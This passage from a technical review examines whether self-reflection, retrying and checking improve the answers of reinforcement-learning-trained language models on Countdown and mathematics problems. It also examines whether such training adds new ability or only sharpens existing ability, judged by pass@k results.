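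Checking an answer of that kind requires general knowledge or a fresh calculation. Lee and colleagues speculate that models may represent the outcome similarly in such cases, but they did not test this. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* examines OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20b and 120b on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and identifies self-verification as an important influence on the outcome of their strategic problem solving. But those models are larger and did not learn from a Countdown reward, so the study doesn't show whether a small model trained on Countdown can check an attempt other than by matching numbers.

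## Does retrying and checking make the answers better?

Retrying and checking probably improve answers on Countdown, because each retry is a new chance to hit the target and the model can easily tell whether it has. None of the small Countdown runs measured this effect directly, so this is an inference from the structure of the game and a few related experiments. On mathematics problems, most reflection leaves the answer unchanged, and responses in which the model changes course tend to be wrong more often than the rest.

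### Superficial self-reflection

Liu and colleagues read responses from the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that reflection had four kinds of outcome:

1. The model double-checked a right answer and kept it.
2. It corrected a mistake.
3. It changed a right answer to a wrong one. In their example, x = 12 became x = 4.
4. It kept reflecting and never gave a valid answer.

Reflection was labeled superficial if it spoiled a right answer or never produced a valid one. The label depends on how the response ends, so if the model fixed a real error but later made another, the response would still count as wrong.

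When Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained Qwen2.5-32B with reinforcement learning, it saw models replace correct answers with wrong ones, which it named the "Oops Moment". In one response, the model had already solved the problem when it wrote "Wait, let me double check...". It then brought in an irrelevant complication about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and gave the wrong answer, 15. The team calls this prevalent, but its two examples can't show whether reflection ruins more answers than it fixes.

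Liu and colleagues also counted reflective phrases in right and wrong responses from a smaller base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. At every temperature, most of the phrases were in wrong responses, and the researchers concluded that base models are prone to superficial self-reflection.

The count is not enough to support that conclusion. With the same prompt, this model solved only 33.0% of MATH-500 problems, so about two-thirds of the phrases would appear in wrong responses even if reflection made no difference. The count also included every occurrence of a phrase, so a response that repeated "recheck" 20 times in a loop counted the same as 20 responses that used it once each.

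Hard problems add to the distortion, because they both invite reflection and produce wrong answers. Here are invented figures for 1,000 responses to easy problems and 1,000 to hard ones:

| Problems | With reflection | Correct | Without reflection | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 90 (90%) | 900 | 720 (80%) |
| Hard | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 60 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 170 (34%) | 1,500 | 780 (52%) |

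Reflective responses score ten points higher than non-reflective ones on both the easy and the hard problems. Overall, they score 18 points lower because most of the reflection happens on hard problems.

Liu and colleagues avoided this problem in their analysis of R1-Zero by comparing responses to the same question. They took the MATH questions on which at least one of eight responses contained reflection and sampled 100 responses to each. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

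This is limited evidence against reflection, because it also implies that reflective responses were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions. Questions that R1-Zero always gets right also count as ones where reflection brought no improvement. Liu and colleagues claim only that reflection does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, and add that it may still have helped the model explore during training.

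Comparing answers to the same question still can't isolate the effect of reflection, because a model may reflect mainly when an attempt is already going badly. Answers with reflection could then be wrong more often even if reflection helps.

### Changes of course in a million responses

*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* uses far more data, though none from Countdown. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO on cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles to free a blocked car. They tested 20 checkpoints from each run at four temperatures, with eight responses per problem. They collected just over a million responses in total, including responses from two larger models to mathematics problems. GPT-4o marked the responses in which the model switched strategies.

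Only 6.31% of the responses contained such a shift. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, responses with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for those without one. However, about 83% of its shifts came from Rush Hour, which it almost never solved with or without a shift. The gap therefore mostly reflects how much harder Rush Hour was for the model than the other two tasks.

On the mathematics problems, accuracy was 14.4% for responses with a shift and 32.7% for those without. The 18-point gap shrank to about 8 points when the researchers compared responses to the same problem, so more than half of it came from differences between problems. At the highest temperature, the same comparison gave a gap of about 6 points. On crosswords, again comparing responses to the same problem, those with a shift were about 3 points more accurate across all temperatures, a difference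 too small to distinguish from chance, and 3 points less accurate at the highest temperature.

The researchers also queried the model again after each response, adding the cue "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second round corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. Only the second answer counted towards the 40.6%, so the gain did not come from having two chances. Reconsidering can evidently help a model even when its spontaneous changes of approach usually don't, perhaps because it makes them at the wrong moments.

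Reinforcement learning improved these models only slightly. It raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics from 31% to 35%, whereas the models in the Countdown runs went from solving a few per cent of the puzzles or less to solving around half. The results are therefore weak evidence about reflection in a model that reinforcement learning has greatly improved.

### Better first answers or better second thoughts?

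Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, studied what a model does after it first reaches an answer. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models, with 7 to 685 billion parameters, on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line that contained a candidate answer, and a program checked each candidate. The researchers counted everything after the first candidate as reflection.

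More than 90% of reflections did not change the answer, right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Kang and colleagues also compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points from better first answers and 0.1 from reflection, while the 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3. Both models had already learned to imitate long reasoning traces, so a base model might change differently.

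This method measures only the reflection that comes after the first candidate answer. If a model notices a mistake halfway through a solution, fixes it and then gives its first answer, the result counts as a good first try. The study shows that reconsidering a finished answer rarely helps, but checking partway through a solution could still be valuable.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to multiply four-digit by five-digit numbers, using either reinforcement learning or supervised training on solutions that contained reflection. They then tested both versions on other lengths, with 100 problems each:

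| Digits | Before training | Imitating reflective solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 74% | 96% | 98% |
| 3 × 5 | 5% | 94% | 92% |
| 3 × 6 | 1% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 × 7 | 4% | 4% | 72% |
| 3 × 9 | 1% | 0% | 34% |

To explain the gap on longer numbers, they separated proposing an answer from deciding whether to keep it. Suppose that each proposal is right with probability *p*, that the model accepts a right proposal with probability *a*, and that it rejects a wrong one with probability *r*. Each round then has three possible results. The model accepts a right answer with probability *pa*, accepts a wrong one with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*), or tries again with probability *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on gives

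accuracy = *pa* ÷ (1 − [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*r*])

Both versions usually accepted right answers. The version trained by reinforcement learning also rejected 40% to 60% of wrong ones, even on the longest numbers. The other version's rejection rate fell to nearly zero, so it almost always kept its first answer. Its first answers also got worse faster as the numbers got longer, but Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly to better decisions about which answers to accept or reject.

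The two studies make different comparisons, so they don't contradict each other. Kang and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with imitation. We can't tell from the multiplication results how far reinforcement learning improved the original model's decisions. The researchers also identified rejections by phrases such as "Let me recompute", which would miss retries that the model didn't announce.

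### Why Countdown is different

The same formula shows how much a reliable check is worth on Countdown. Take the puzzle with 19, 36, 55 and 7 and the target 65, on which a randomly chosen path succeeds once in 64 tries. Suppose a model proposes paths at random, always accepts a right one and can try as often as it likes:

| Share of wrong attempts rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.6% |
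| 50% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 13.7% |
| 99% | 61.3% |
| 99.9% | 94.1% |
| 100% | 100% |

Rejecting half of the wrong attempts, roughly what the multiplication model managed, hardly helps here, because a search produces an average of 63 wrong attempts before a correct one. Rejecting 99% of them raises accuracy almost fortyfold, even if the attempts themselves are no better.

Checking can realistically be this reliable on Countdown, because the model only has to compare its result with the target in the prompt, as the model Lee and colleagues examined did. On a competition problem, the model could easily repeat its original mistake while checking.

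The formula also confirms that rejecting a right answer lowers final accuracy less than accepting a wrong one. If a model rejects every wrong attempt and can try enough times, its final accuracy is 100%, even if it also rejects most of the right ones.

Retries also help more on Countdown than on many mathematics problems. A student who has misread a question will probably get it wrong again, but a failed attempt at Countdown doesn't make the next one less likely to work. A model can do even better than random guessing if it avoids repeating attempts. If only one of the four plus-and-minus combinations of three numbers works, four random guesses will find it 68% of the time, while trying each combination once will always find it.

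A failed attempt can also suggest what to try next. In the response from Cai and colleagues with the target 194, the model first adds all five numbers and gets 86. It then switches to multiplication, starting with 45 × 2, which is sensible because no sum of those numbers could reach 194.

On such a task, reflections would fall into Kang and colleagues' categories in very different proportions. Lee and colleagues' sample response for 20, 14 and 40 lists four combinations that miss the target and a fifth that hits it. If every combination counts as a candidate answer, none of the four reflections confirms an earlier answer, and the last one turns a wrong answer into a right one. The low rate of correction on mathematics problems therefore shouldn't be assumed to hold for Countdown.

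### One long search or many short answers?

A model can make more attempts at a puzzle by retrying within one response, or a user can sample many separate responses and keep any that works. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* compares these approaches on four-number puzzles, using the same amount of computation for each.

The researchers trained two models from scratch, each with only 17 million parameters. One learned from a search program's complete records, including dead ends, and wrote out its search in a single response. The other learned from 285,000 correct solutions with no dead ends. The researchers sampled many answers from this second model and counted a puzzle as solved if any answer was right.

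On Countdown, sampling many short answers consistently beat running one long search, partly because a long search takes more computation than several short answers with the same total number of tokens. Each new token draws on all the earlier ones, so the computation for a response grows with the square of its length.

The search model also learned the program's weaknesses. It tended to make the most mistakes on the puzzles that were hardest for the program, while the other model solved most of its puzzles in fewer than ten samples. Enlarging the search model from 3 million to 144 million parameters did not improve its results. But after training on shorter records that left out one step of each search, it did about as well as the other model, which suggests that much of the original text was unnecessary.

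On Sudoku the long search did better, and the researchers attribute the difference to the greater depth of the search. So the Countdown result does not apply to backtracking in general. It also comes from models that learned to search by imitating one program, whereas a model trained on rewards has more freedom to find its own way of searching.

Sampling many answers also requires a way to pick out the right one, which a short program can do on Countdown. In TinyZero-style training, however, each response earned its own reward, so extra attempts could raise that reward only if they were part of the same response. This encourages the model to learn to retry within a response, even if separate samples would use less computation.

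### New ability or more frequent success?

If a trained model solves a puzzle on its first response that the base model would have solved within 64 responses, training may only have made correct responses more likely, without adding any ability. Researchers call this sharpening, and they test for it with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves with at least one of *k* sampled responses.

The chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries at rate *p* is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, as it is for the groups sampled in training, so small differences in *p* matter less as *n* grows. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), the base model Qwen3-4B-Base solved 1.3% of four-number Countdown puzzles, and standard GRPO training raised this to 51.1%. If every puzzle were equally hard, the base model would match that score with 55 tries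 per puzzle. On a mix of three- and four-number puzzles, training raised accuracy from 3.5% to 73.8%, which the base model would match with 38 tries per puzzle under the same assumption.

Those are minimum estimates, since the base model's successes may be concentrated on easy puzzles. The study doesn't report pass@k for the base model, so it provides no measurement to check the estimates against.

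Evidence for sharpening comes mainly from mathematics. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work by Yue and colleagues, among others, in which base models solved more problems than their trained versions when both had many tries. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a Qwen3-14B run, where training raised single-try accuracy by 2.1 percentage points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 tries from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do. One run is weak support for that conclusion, especially if the test had only 30 problems, as the two figures suggest, because the fall would then be from 20 problems solved to 19.

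*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also offers a counterexample. Its training method, MaxRL, produced a version of Qwen3-4B-Base that solved three AIME 2025 problems that neither the base model nor a GRPO-trained version, which is closer to the Countdown runs, had solved. The base model assigned very low probabilities to the successful responses, but it could still have produced them, and three problems are few.

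*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* has Countdown results on both sides of this question, because the researchers also trained their two small models with GRPO. The model that had learned only from correct solutions showed almost pure sharpening. After GRPO, it solved 82 of 200 new puzzles with a single answer each (the paper also gives this as 42.5%, which would be 85), but it could already solve all 82 within 64 samples before GRPO. Its answers also became less varied, which is part of sharpening, so extra samples helped it less than before.

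The search model improved at every computing budget. With its longest responses, it solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, compared with 57% for the program it had learned from. The puzzles it solved after a given number of mistakes also overlapped less with the program's. The researchers conclude that it had discovered new search strategies, although it saw no new puzzles during GRPO. But the model had only one long search per puzzle in this test, so we can't tell from the results whether the earlier version would have solved the same puzzles with many samples.

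Park and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that training can produce new ability on Countdown. They removed from the training set every puzzle built on the form A ÷ B + C, including longer ones such as A ÷ B + C + D. The base model could already write expressions of these forms, but it very rarely used them on puzzles that those forms would solve, even with 512 times the training budget. Trained on the remaining puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to use the missing forms correctly, starting with the three-number one.

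Training could not have rewarded those forms directly, so the model must have transferred something it learned on other puzzles. Park and colleagues think it learned to combine familiar steps in new ways. It may instead have learned to try many combinations and recognise a match, which would find the missing forms along with the others. Park and colleagues also allow that the base model may have had a very weak version of the skill, which training could have strengthened.

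The models also solved some puzzles longer than those they had trained on. After training on three and four numbers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68% of five-number puzzles and 41% of six-number ones within 32 samples. On five-number puzzles, it soon produced most of the possible solution forms at least once, but took much longer to use them reliably. Both sides of the dispute can cite this result, since the model first found new kinds of solution and then became more reliable at using them.

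Accuracy also varied with the shape of the solution. On four-number puzzles, the 1.5-billion-parameter model was right 88% of the time when its answer divided one pair of numbers by another, but 61% of the time when it divided a single number by a three-number expression. Park and colleagues suggest that the second shape is harder because the model has to choose division before computing the divisor.

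For the smaller puzzles, pass@k with a large *k* can't settle whether training added any ability. With 256 tries, picking paths at random has a 98% chance of solving the puzzle with 19, 36, 55 and 7, which is better than most trained models do with one response. By that standard, training has added nothing, because random guessing already solves the puzzle. But solving it in one response of limited length takes good proposals, correct arithmetic and a reliable check, and a model can improve at all three without solving any puzzle that random guessing couldn't eventually solve.
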